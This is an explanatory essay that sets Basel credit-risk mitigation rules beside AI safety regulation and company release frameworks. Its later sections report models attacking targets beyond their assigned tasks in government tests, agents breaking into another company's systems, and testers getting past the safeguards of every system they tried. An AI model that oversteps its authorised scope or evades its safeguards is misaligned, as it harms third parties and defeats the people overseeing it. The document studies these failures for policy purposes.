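The most common credit derivative is the credit default swap. A guarantee pays when the borrower misses a payment, but a swap pays only after one of the "credit events" listed in the contract. The Committee therefore requires the contract to list at least failure to pay, bankruptcy or a similar inability to pay, and a restructuring that forgives or postpones part of the debt and causes the lender a loss. The contract may not expire before the end of any grace period that must pass before a missed payment becomes a default.

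The parties can settle in two ways. The bank can hand over the loan and receive its full face value, in which case the loan agreement must not let anyone unreasonably withhold consent to the transfer. Or the seller can pay cash for the difference between the debt's face value and its value after the event, in which case the bank needs a robust way to value the debt and a fixed period in which to do so.

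Cash settlement often uses a different debt from the one the bank holds, because the company's bonds have a market price and its loans may not. The Committee allows this if the reference debt ranks equal to or below the bank's loan, the same legal entity owes both, and a default on one legally entitles lenders to treat the other as in default. The ranking rule protects the bank from too small a payment. Suppose the company defaults and the example loan turns out to be worth 60 cents on the euro, a loss of €40 million. These are the payments on a €100 million swap:

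| Reference debt | Value after default | Swap pays | Bank's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured bond, ranking above the loan | 90 cents | €10m | Loses €30m |
| Bond ranking equal to the loan | 60 cents | €40m | Breaks even |
| Subordinated bond | 20 cents | €80m | Gains €40m |

The Committee bars the first arrangement and permits the other two. The same ranking and entity rules apply if the contract uses a different debt to decide whether a credit event has happened.

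The seller may not decide alone whether a credit event has occurred. Since 2009, Determinations Committees, which are panels of dealers and investors, have ruled on credit events for everyone who trades the standard contract. The Basel Committee accepts them because a buyer can ask for a ruling and the panel is independent of the seller. The panels are less independent than this suggests, since their dealers also sell protection, but a panel of competing firms is still a better judge than the firm that owes the money.

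Total return swaps, in which the seller takes over all the gains and losses on a loan, also qualify, unless the bank books the swap payments as income without writing down the loan. If the loan falls from €100 million to €90 million, the swap pays the bank €10 million. A bank that booked the payment as income and left the loan at €100 million would report €10 million of capital that it does not have.

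### Contracts that earn partial credit

Many swaps don't cover restructuring. In 2000 the American insurer Conseco persuaded its banks to extend a loan, which counted as a credit event. Some banks used their swaps to sell Conseco's cheapest long-dated bonds at face value, though the extension had cost them little. Sellers became wary of the restructuring clause, and the standard North American contract has omitted it since 2009.

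For these contracts, the Basel Committee recognises 60% of the protection, up to 60% of the loan. A €100 million derivative without restructuring counts as protecting €60 million of the example loan. If the seller is a bank with a 30% risk weight, the minimum capital is €4.64 million, compared with €2.4 million for a contract that includes restructuring. A €50 million derivative counts as protecting €30 million, and a €150 million derivative only €60 million.

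The discount does not apply to loans to companies if every lender must agree to any change in the loan's maturity, principal, interest, currency or ranking, and the country has a well-established bankruptcy code. Any lender can then block a restructuring, so the company must pay in full or default, and the swap covers a default. The veto over ranking matters because some American loan agreements have let a majority of lenders move their own claims ahead of the rest.

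The Committee does not explain the 60% figure in the chapter. It would be accurate if 40% of a bank's losses on such loans came from restructurings that never led to a missed payment or a bankruptcy. That share seems high for large American companies, which usually restructure in bankruptcy court, and more plausible where banks and companies negotiate restructurings privately.

The current American rule applies the 60% without the exception for lenders with a veto, and the March 2026 proposals would relax it. If a bank avoided the discount altogether, its requirement in the example would fall by €2.24 million. The risk is that a bank agrees to a restructuring for commercial reasons, perhaps to keep a customer, and then bears the loss without payment from the swap.

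#### Thresholds and shared losses

Some contracts excuse the provider from paying small losses. The Committee gives the part of the loan below such a threshold a risk weight of 1,250%. Since 1,250% × 8% is 100%, the bank must hold a euro of capital for every euro below the threshold. If the €60 million guarantee in the example excluded the first €1 million of loss, the calculation would be:

risk-weighted assets = €1m × 1,250% + €59m × 30% + €40m × 100% = €70.2m

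minimum capital = €70.2m × 8% = €5.62m

The threshold raises the requirement by almost €1 million. On a guarantee of the whole loan, a threshold of about €5.7 million would cancel all the relief. The charge is severe compared with the capital for an unprotected loan. The bank holds €8 million against an unprotected loan that would cost it €40 million on default, which is 20 cents per euro of loss. For losses below the threshold, it holds 100 cents per euro. Banks can usually avoid the charge by negotiating the threshold away.

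How the parties share larger losses also matters. If the loan defaults and the bank loses €40 million before protection, three contracts for €60 million would produce very different payments:

| Contract | Guarantor pays | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor bears 60% of every loss | €24m | €16m |
| Guarantor bears the first €60m of loss | €40m | €0 |
| Guarantor bears losses beyond the first €40m | €0 | €40m |

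The bank gets proportional relief for a contract like the one in the top row, applying the guarantor's risk weight to €60 million and the borrower's to €40 million. The other two contracts divide the loss by seniority, so the bank must use the rules for securitisations.

#### Baskets

A first-to-default swap covers a group of borrowers, pays for the first one that defaults, and then ends. The Basel Committee gives no relief for it, or for contracts that pay on the second or a later default.

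Suppose a bank has lent €20 million to each of five companies and buys €20 million of protection through a first-to-default swap. If each company has a 1% chance of default and the defaults are independent, the swap covers about 98% of the expected defaults. Capital is meant for bad years, when several companies may fail together. Even in the one-in-a-thousand year used in the internal ratings-based formula, when 14% of such borrowers default, the swap would cover about 76% of the expected defaults. Giving the swap zero credit is therefore stricter than the risk requires, at least when the companies are in different industries. Basel II allowed capital relief on one loan in the basket.

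A seller of the same contract must add up the risk weights of all five companies, to a maximum of 1,250%. If each weight is 100%, the seller needs €8 million of capital, as much as if it had made all five loans. The buyer also needs €8 million.

#### Protection in another currency

If the protection is in a different currency from the loan, the bank reduces it with this formula:

protected amount = G × (1 − Hfx)

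G is the nominal amount of the protection, and Hfx is 8% when the bank revalues daily. If the bank revalues less often, it scales Hfx up as it does for collateral. With daily revaluation, a dollar guarantee worth €60 million protects €55.2 million, and the requirement is €4.91 million. With revaluation every 20 business days, the haircut rises to 13.6% and the requirement to €5.10 million.

The discounts compound. A €100 million derivative that omits restructuring, is in dollars, and ends a year before the four-year loan protects only about €40.5 million, which leaves a capital requirement of €5.73 million.

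### The dispute over credit insurance

Banks that finance trade often buy insurance against a borrower's failure to pay. The policy works much like a guarantee, but it usually has exclusions and gives the policyholder duties, such as telling the insurer everything material about the risk. Banks, insurers and supervisors have argued for years over whether such a policy can count as unconditional.

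In February 2018 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) proposed that a guarantor should have to pay within days of a missed payment, not weeks or months. According to the PRA's *Credit risk mitigation* (2019), several of the 31 respondents objected that this rule would disqualify credit insurance and many government-backed guarantees. Some added that a contractual deadline means little once the bank and the guarantor are in dispute.

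The PRA dropped the deadline, though it said it had seen insurers leave disputed claims unpaid for long periods on policies that banks were counting towards capital relief. Under an earlier answer from the European Banking Authority (EBA), a period of uncertain length that depends on events the bank cannot influence still fails the test.

The PRA was firmer about exclusions. It accepts an exclusion that is immaterial to the loan and to the risk that the borrower defaults. In many cases, a policy would not qualify if it excluded defaults caused by a cyber attack. For many international trade loans, a policy would also not qualify if it excluded defaults caused by political or civil unrest, which is one of the likelier reasons a foreign buyer would not pay.

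Duties of disclosure are harder to classify. The bank controls what it tells the insurer, so a duty to disclose does not obviously breach a test about events outside the bank's control. But the insurer may argue years later that the bank left something out, and a court will then decide whether it did. The PRA first proposed that the eligibility test should include whether a provider could in practice escape or reduce its liability. It later removed that question from the test and told banks to treat the possibility as a residual risk, for which they might need extra capital. A bank using the foundation internal ratings-based approach could also choose a probability of default between the borrower's and the insurer's.

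The PRA's near-final guidance, *Credit risk mitigation* (2024), confirms that banks may count credit insurance that meets the definition of unfunded protection, a third party's promise to pay. A bank treats the policy as a guarantee or a credit derivative, depending on how the policy works. "Incontrovertible" means that the wording leaves the provider no practical scope to dispute its liability. The bank must manage the risk of breaking its own obligations, such as paying premiums on time or keeping an agreed share of the loan uninsured. The PRA deleted the passage on an intermediate probability of default, leaving supervisors to deal with residual risk by requiring extra capital. The PRA's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) reports that the final rules made no substantive changes outside market risk.

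In the European Union, the argument has been about how much a bank would recover if the insurer failed. Under the foundation approach, a bank replaces the borrower's probability of default with the insurer's and may use the loss given default for a claim on a financial firm, which is 45%. If a mid-sized insurer with a 0.1% probability of default covers €60 million of the example loan, the capital on that part is about €1.95 million. With a loss given default of 22%, it would be €0.95 million.

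The 22% comes from ITFA (2025), a trade finance industry body, which says it is the most that the evidence on direct lending to insurers supports. The EBA found in 2020 that preferential treatment was not justified, and EBA (2024) again called for the EU to align its rules with Basel. A trade press report, GTR's *Credit insurance market braces for Basel 3.1*, quotes the EBA's view that the evidence was "not sufficient to warrant a deviation". No credit insurer in the EU had defaulted, so there were no losses to measure. The PRA declined special treatment in September 2024 for a similar reason, according to the credit insurers' association ICISA in *EBA publishes report long awaited report on the use of credit insurance*.

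ITFA's figure may well be more accurate than 45%, particularly since EU law ranks policyholders ahead of most other creditors when an insurer fails. But the PRA is worried that a healthy insurer will refuse to pay, and data on failed insurers don't measure that risk. Figures on how many claims insurers paid in full, and how quickly, would be more useful. After discussing payout rates with some insurers and government-backed guarantors, the PRA concluded that full substitution might be too generous for policies with broad or vague terms, but would probably be appropriate for most other kinds of guarantee.

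### Prepaid protection

Cash that a bank raises by issuing credit-linked notes counts as cash collateral, because a protection provider that has paid in advance cannot refuse to pay later. If investors buy €60 million of euro-denominated notes linked to the example loan for its full four years, the capital requirement is €3.2 million, compared with €4.64 million for a guarantee from a bank with a 30% risk weight.

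The list of eligible providers does not apply to these notes, so an unrated hedge fund can provide the protection. The contract must still meet the tests for credit derivatives. Its list of credit events matters as much as in an ordinary swap, because the bank must repay the investors in full if its loss comes from an event not on the list.

American rules have no clear place for notes that a bank issues directly, since the cash investors pay for them belongs to the bank and is not collateral in the usual sense. The Federal Reserve has approved such deals bank by bank since 2023. The March 2026 proposals would write prepaid protection into the rules, so banks would no longer have to make individual requests. The main weakness would remain, which is that much of the risk returns to the bank if it lends investment funds the money to buy its notes and the funds can repay only from those notes.

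### The rise and removal of double default

Substitution gives a bank no credit for the fact that it loses money only if the borrower and the guarantor both default. The Committee, which had refused such credit in 2001, changed its mind in 2005, when it and the international body of securities regulators adopted a formula for banks on the internal ratings-based approach:

K = K0 × (0.15 + 160 × PDg)

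K0 is the requirement for the loan without protection, calculated mainly with the borrower's probability of default and the guarantor's loss given default. PDg is the guarantor's probability of default. For a guarantor with a 0.1% chance of default, the multiplier is 0.31. The formula assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the financial condition of the borrower and that of the guarantor, and an even stronger link between the guarantor and the economy.

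A bank could choose between this formula and substitution for each eligible loan. The table compares them for a fully guaranteed four-year loan of €100 million, with a 45% loss given default and without the 6% that Basel II added to all results from banks' models:

| Borrower's chance of default | Guarantor's chance of default | No guarantee | Substitution | Double default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
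| 1% | 0.1% | €8.9m | €3.3m | €4.0m |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | €3.3m | €3.3m | €1.0m |

For the company in the running example, the double default formula gave less relief than substitution. It helped banks that bought protection on strong companies. A guarantee from a bank as strong as the borrower makes the loan safer, but it brings no relief under substitution. The double default formula cut the requirement in that case by 69%.

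The formula's weak point was the correlation, which nobody could estimate well because strong companies and strong banks rarely default in the same year. The Committee removed the formula in the 2017 reforms. The amended text in the Basel Committee's *Hedging of counterparty credit risk exposures* (2025) repeats the present rule that banks may not take account of double default when recognising protection, and that the adjusted risk weight may not fall below that of a direct loan to the provider. acts.co.za's *Subregulation (14) Credit risk mitigation* marks the double default paragraph in South Africa's bank regulations as deleted. American rules still contain a version of the formula for the largest banks' models, but the March 2026 proposals would remove both.

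A bank that hedges a loan to a very strong company therefore gets little or no capital relief for the hedge. Removing the 2005 formula loses some accuracy, but the formula gave its largest discounts where there was the least evidence on joint defaults.

### Protection on derivatives

For most loans the sum at risk is known in advance, so a guarantee for a fixed amount covers a fixed share. But the sum a derivative counterparty might owe changes with the market. A bank could buy $14 of protection on a set of trades and be owed $25 when the counterparty fails.

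In October 2025 the Committee amended its rules to allow for this. Its example is a set of trades with a current value of zero and an allowance of $10 for future changes, which the standardised approach multiplies by 1.4 to give an exposure of $14. Under the present rules, a $14 credit default swap moves the entire exposure to the protection seller. The amendment makes the bank recalculate the exposure as if it had received $14 in cash collateral. The recalculated figure, $7.07, keeps the counterparty's risk weight, and only the remaining $6.93 gets the seller's. The last column below assumes weights of 100% for the counterparty and 30% for the seller:

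| Protection | Exposure at the counterparty's weight | Exposure at the seller's weight | Risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $14.00 | $0 | $14.00 |
| $14 swap, present rules | $0 | $14.00 | $4.20 |
| $14 in cash collateral | $7.07 | $0 | $7.07 |
| $14 swap, amended rules | $7.07 | $6.93 | $9.15 |
| Swap paying half of any loss, up to $14, amended rules | $8.87 | $5.13 | $10.41 |

The second and third rows show why the change was needed. A bank's promise of $14 earned more relief than $14 in cash, although cash is safer. The amended figures never reach zero, because the formula keeps at least 5% of the allowance for future changes however much protection the bank buys.

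ISDA and the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, argued that the November 2024 draft overstated the remaining risk, according to *Hedging of Counterparty Credit Risk Exposures* (2025), a summary by the consultancy Iason. In the simpler final text, the Committee dropped a rule that the unprotected part could be no smaller than the original exposure minus the maximum payout. It also confined the amendment to derivatives, leaving out securitisations and the repos that banks measure with internal models.

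The amendment does not apply to swaps with unlimited protection, which gives banks a reason to ask for them. The Basel Committee says it will watch for sellers that offer unlimited protection to avoid the new rule. It will also watch for banks that restructure their trades, and may extend the rule if it finds them. Members have until 1 November 2028 to adopt the amendment, and the Committee has asked them to do so as soon as practical.

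### Whether protection made banks safer

Regulators require less capital from a bank with protected loans because they assume it has less to lose. But Bernadette Minton, René Stulz and Rohan Williamson found that only 23 of 395 large American banks used credit derivatives in 2005, before the financial crisis. The protection these banks held against their own loans covered less than 2% of their lending. Most of their contracts came from acting as dealers for customers.

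Banks can also take new risks with the capital that protection releases. In the example, a full guarantee from a bank with a 30% risk weight releases €5.6 million, enough to support another €70 million of lending to similar companies. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that banks using more credit derivatives supplied more credit, though mainly as large term loans to big companies. Susan Shan, Dragon Tang and Hong Yan found that banks took more risk after they began to use credit default swaps.

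These studies cannot fully separate cause from effect, since a bank that plans to expand its riskier lending has good reason to start buying protection. Their findings are still consistent with the rules, under which substitution measures how much safer one loan has become and the bank decides what to do with the capital it saves.

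## How AI rules and company frameworks count safeguards today

A guarantee can lower the capital a bank holds against a loan, but it does not change the borrower's own credit rating. AI rules similarly separate a model's classification from the assessment of its safeguards. Some rules determine which models carry extra duties, and a safeguard such as a misuse filter does not exempt a model from them. Other rules determine whether a model with those duties is safe enough to release. Safeguards matter a great deal in that second decision, although no regulator has quantified how much they count.

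### Which models the European Union covers

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on companies that develop "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are versatile models, like the ones behind the leading chatbots, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale damage. Developers must test these models for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

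Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk.

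The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe what would persuade the Commission. A developer may use benchmark scores and details of the model's design and training to try to show that its model is less capable than the presumption implies. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the Commission will consider how far the model is above the threshold. A developer may also concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it is harmless anyway, though mitigations "already or planned to be implemented are not suitable grounds" for that argument.

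Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its misuse filter blocks every dangerous request in testing. The filter makes no difference to the model's classification if the model is as capable as the best ones. If the model scores far below them, the company may avoid the classification even without a filter. The duties apply while the Commission considers the company's argument. A company that wins must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

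This strictness is sensible because the duties include testing whether the safeguards work. If a filter could remove the duties, the company would no longer have to show anyone that the filter was effective. The company would also be counting the same safeguard twice, once to escape classification and again to justify release, which the Basel rules forbid for credit protection. The drawback is that a company gets no lighter status for building better safeguards and can only use them to meet its duties.

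The line between a safeguard and a capability is not always clear. A filter leaves the model's abilities intact, but removing virology papers from the training data changes what the model can do. The Commission asks developers who contest the presumption how they selected their data, so the removal could count as evidence. It probably wouldn't be enough, since a model that knows little virology may still match the best models at most other things.

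#### Release mode

A company can offer a model through a hosted service and keep control of the software, or it can let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. The European Commission treats both as placing the model on the market, so the choice does not change the model's classification. A developer that publishes its model under an open licence can be exempt from some paperwork, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Commission's *General FAQ* lists open-source models among those with additional obligations.

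This may change, because the Commission can amend the thresholds. According to *Recital 111*, thresholds "could take into account" how a company will place a model on the market and how many users it may affect. The number of users and the tools a model can use already matter when the Commission designates a model individually, which it can do even below 10^25 operations. The Commission explains in its guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A company with a mid-sized model might therefore make designation less likely by giving the model fewer tools, which is the nearest thing in the EU rules to a safeguard that affects status. A company can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but it must offer new reasons.

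### California and New York

California's *SB 53*, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its main duties fall on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. The coverage test has no exception for models with good safeguards or for models offered only through a hosted service.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law also requires them to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The framework must cover how the company judges, before it releases a model, whether its safeguards are adequate, but the state does not set the standard they must meet. A company that wrote a weak standard and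 followed it would probably comply, though customers, journalists and competitors could read the standard.

New York came closer to setting its own standard. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Safeguards would have been the natural evidence on whether a risk was unreasonable, and courts might eventually have had to decide how much evidence was enough. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

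### The EU test of acceptable risk

The EU has a more detailed procedure for deciding whether a covered model is safe enough, in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary. Most leading Western developers signed the chapter in 2025, but Meta refused. A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets its duties under the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof.

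Each signatory writes a framework that divides every systemic risk into tiers, mainly according to what a model can do. In it, the company describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when its models will reach the next one. Before release, the company analyses each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If not, the company must add safeguards and repeat the analysis. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company sets its own level of acceptable risk in advance and may release the model only if every systemic risk meets that level.

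The Code also requires a safety margin. The company cannot release a model that only just meets its criteria, because its measurements could be wrong. The margin must allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, for tests that missed some of its abilities, and for safeguards that people get round or switch off.

Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards if it can complete 50% of a set of simulated cyber attacks. Suppose also that better prompting after release has raised its earlier models' scores by up to eight percentage points. A margin of ten points would then be reasonable, and a new model that scored 43% would need further safeguards before release. The Code does not prescribe a figure for the margin. In this respect the margin resembles the haircuts that banks used to estimate for themselves, except that banks had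 years of daily prices to work from.

A company must normally have independent outsiders evaluate its model. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions. The company can show that the model is "similarly safe" to an older one that already complies with the Code, or that no qualified evaluator was available. The similarity comparison rests partly on benchmark scores. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI systems, puts such comparisons under their own heading in a sample framework for companies to adapt.

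Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves effort when the update is minor and outsiders have examined the earlier model thoroughly. It is less reliable for safeguards, because the newer model can have the same scores but more users, new tools or a less thoroughly tested filter. Small differences can also add up. If each of ten successive models is 2% more capable than the last and counts as similar to it, the tenth is about 22% more capable than the model that outsiders tested.

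The Code requires a signatory to review its framework at least every 12 months, and earlier if it has reason to think that its safeguards have become, or will become, materially less effective. The early review depends on the signatory itself noticing the decline. The signatory must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of any update within five business days.

### What companies require before release

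*Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025), part of an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared company practice with the Code's rule on release decisions. It listed published frameworks for five of eight companies and none for the other three, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical". Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do harm inside the company. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence on the safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The framework sets no maximum failure rate. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements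 if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and judges that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the company planned to revise its rules after its agents broke into another company's systems.

Anthropic used to tie each level of capability to a required set of safeguards and promised to pause development if it could not put them in place. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that relies on published safety plans and on risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether its safeguards are good enough for it to continue therefore depends partly on its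 competitors. The reasoning is that one careful company can do little good by stopping if less careful ones carry on. But the harm a model can do does not shrink because a competitor is close behind, just as a bank's losses on a bad loan do not depend on how much capital its rivals hold.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first applied its Critical level in 2026. According to Reuters, it said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached that level for cyber attacks, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls. It confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow.

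OpenAI used its safeguards to decide who could do what with Astra, without claiming that they made the model any less than Critical. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. This is close to the EU's approach, in which capability determines the category and safeguards affect the terms of release, except that OpenAI made both decisions itself.

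On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In simulations, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Because the filters were off, the figure does not describe the product customers use, but it still matters for judging the safeguards. Restricting access is a good defence against customers who want to attack somebody, but a model could still go beyond the legitimate task a trustworthy customer gives it.

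According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the public launch of its next release, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the same kind of failure. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

### Results with and without safeguards

The British test is useful because the institute could examine the model without its filters. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should always report results both with and without safeguards, because either one alone can mislead.

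Two models might each help with two out of 100 dangerous tasks when their safeguards are on. With the safeguards off, one might help with four tasks and the other with 80. If a company published only the results with safeguards, the models would look equally safe. If the safeguards failed, the first model would help with twice as many dangerous tasks as the published results showed, and the second with 40 times as many.

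Bowen and colleagues set out what follows from each combination:

| Dangerous capabilities without safeguards | Response to dangerous requests with safeguards | What follows for release |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Refuses | Probably safe, even with public weights |
| None found | Often complies | May be safe, but stronger models will need better safeguards |
| Found | Refuses | May be safe through a restricted hosted service, but not with public weights |
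| Found | Often complies | Unsafe until the company improves the safeguards |

The third row shows why release mode matters to acceptability even though it doesn't affect classification in the EU. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot stop users from removing the safeguards. A developer that hosts the model keeps control of the safeguards, as a lender does with collateral in its own custody, but must still guard against theft.

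When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice in early 2025, few developers reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for its o1 model. Anthropic tested a version of its models that seldom refused, but did not specify how seldom, and published no results with safeguards on. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the protected version. Meta gave one sentence on chemical and biological risks for Llama 3.1 and did not make clear which version it had tested. Independent testers mostly had access only to the protected versions. Some of this has since improved, as the British test of Astra shows.

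Companies have reasons to be reluctant to test models without safeguards and publish the results. A detailed account of what a model can do without safeguards could help an attacker decide which model to target. Bowen and colleagues would therefore let companies send sensitive results to approved government bodies and publish only whether the model passed a given threshold. Companies may also have to build a version without safeguards for the test, since they often train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time.

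Neither result is an upper limit on the harm, because testers may not bring out everything the unprotected model can do, and attackers may later find safeguard weaknesses that the testers missed.

### What independent auditors can confirm

Most published results come from the companies themselves, which have a commercial interest in favourable results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify companies' claims about safety and security, with access to confidential information such as internal records and staff interviews. It grades audits on four assurance levels.

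Brundage and colleagues call the lowest level the peak of current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They could confirm, for instance, that a filter exists and performs as claimed on agreed tests. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 the two highest levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

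An audit at today's level therefore resembles a legal opinion on a pledge, since it depends on assumptions about whatever the auditor did not examine. Opinions on contracts can stay valid for years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit may mislead within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any of them no longer holds. A company that updates its products often would find this condition hard to meet, but without it a certificate could remain in force after the safeguard it describes is gone.

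### The test record

Official tests in 2025 and 2026 showed that safeguards were improving but that none was complete. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute said that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. For requests about biological weapons, its experts needed about ten minutes to do this with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The added time helps a lot against casual misuse but less against a well-funded group, which can pay an expert for seven hours of work.

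Safeguards also varied widely between developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A single discount for all misuse filters would have given DeepSeek far too much credit or the American developers far too little.

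Expert opinion is more favourable. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 specialists about 27 measures. Depending on the type of risk, 51% to 84% agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be. But Uuk and colleagues asked them to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well, and fewer than 8% of them worked in industry. The survey indicates which measures are worth trying but provides little evidence of how often they fail.

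### What nobody has measured

Published tests describe a model on one date, against testers with limited time. They do not show how often a safeguard fails in ordinary use, or whether the failure rate rises as attackers learn and falls after repairs. The EU Code requires companies to monitor their models after release, so some may hold such figures, but there is no public series comparable to the daily prices used to set a haircut.

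Small test samples make this worse. If a filter stops all of 300 dangerous requests, the result shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1%. Up to about 10,000 of a million such requests could still get through. Even this limit assumes that real attempts resemble the test requests, which is doubtful because an attacker who finds a weakness will use it again and tell others.

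It is also unclear how often safeguards fail on the same requests. A company may put a filter on top of a model trained to refuse. If each missed 1% of dangerous requests independently, both would miss only one in 10,000. If the same disguised requests fooled both, the figure would stay close to 1%. Different companies use similar methods, so one new way around them could weaken several products at once, much as one court ruling can invalidate a standard contract at many banks. Testers have published too little on joint failures to show which figure is closer to the truth.

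## Which Basel designs could be used to discount AI safeguards

When a bank's collateral counts for less, the bank holds more capital, which absorbs losses if the discount was still too small. AI developers keep no such reserve. If a regulator credited a misuse filter with only half of its measured effect, the discount would have to change another requirement, such as how often outsiders test the model or which customers may use its most dangerous abilities. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) suggests spending as the equivalent of capital, with regulators requiring investment in safety research in proportion to risk. But research budgets do not compensate victims, so a discount that is too small could do more damage in AI than in banking.

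Ten designs from the Basel rules are candidates, and some transfer much better than others:

| Basel design | Possible use for AI safeguards | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail legal test | Check that the safeguard covers every route to the model | Yes |
| Outright exclusion | Give no credit for safeguards that users can remove | Yes |
| Correlation test | Give no credit for a safeguard that fails when the model does | Yes, with judgement |
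| Substitution | Use an independent tester's result in place of the developer's | Partly |
| Netting | Set a model's benefits against its harms | Only within one kind of harm |
| Haircut table | Take a fixed percentage off each type of safeguard | Not yet |
| 20% floor | Assume that some harm always remains | Yes, with a different figure |
| 60% partial credit | Discount a safeguard with a known gap | For accidents, not attacks |
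| Longer holding period after disputes | Assume slow repairs from a developer with a record of them | Yes |
| Maturity formula | Reduce credit when the safeguard may end before the model does | Yes, with shorter periods |

### Whether a safeguard counts at all

A bank gets no credit for protection that courts would not enforce in every relevant country. The AI equivalent would be a check that the safeguard works on every route to the model. A developer may offer one model through its own app, an interface for programmers, a cloud company's service and internal staff tools. A filter on the app does not protect the other routes, and an attacker needs only one unprotected route. An auditor with access to the developer's systems could check for such gaps now, without estimating how often the filter fails. A developer with a gap on any route should get no credit for the safeguard. This is harsher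 than the banking rule, because a bank whose netting agreement is unenforceable in one country can still net its trades elsewhere.

Safeguards on downloadable weights would fail this check, because users can remove them. A percentage discount would be misleading here, because it implies that some protection survives against a determined user. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, represent the difference with a multiplier, s:

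expected harm under a release condition = s × expected harm under public access to a hosted service

The multiplier is 1 for public access to a hosted service and lower for restricted access. For open weights it can exceed 1, because users can copy and retrain the model, remove its safety layers and build it into automated tools. A regulator could therefore refuse credit for the safeguards and also raise its estimate of the harm. Anterola and colleagues chose their multipliers for illustration, so the direction of each adjustment is more reliable than its size.

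Deliberate gaps in the training data, such as missing virology papers, remain when someone downloads the model. They belong in the assessment of what the model can do, where testers can try to restore the missing knowledge by retraining. If the developer also listed them as a safeguard, they would be counted twice.

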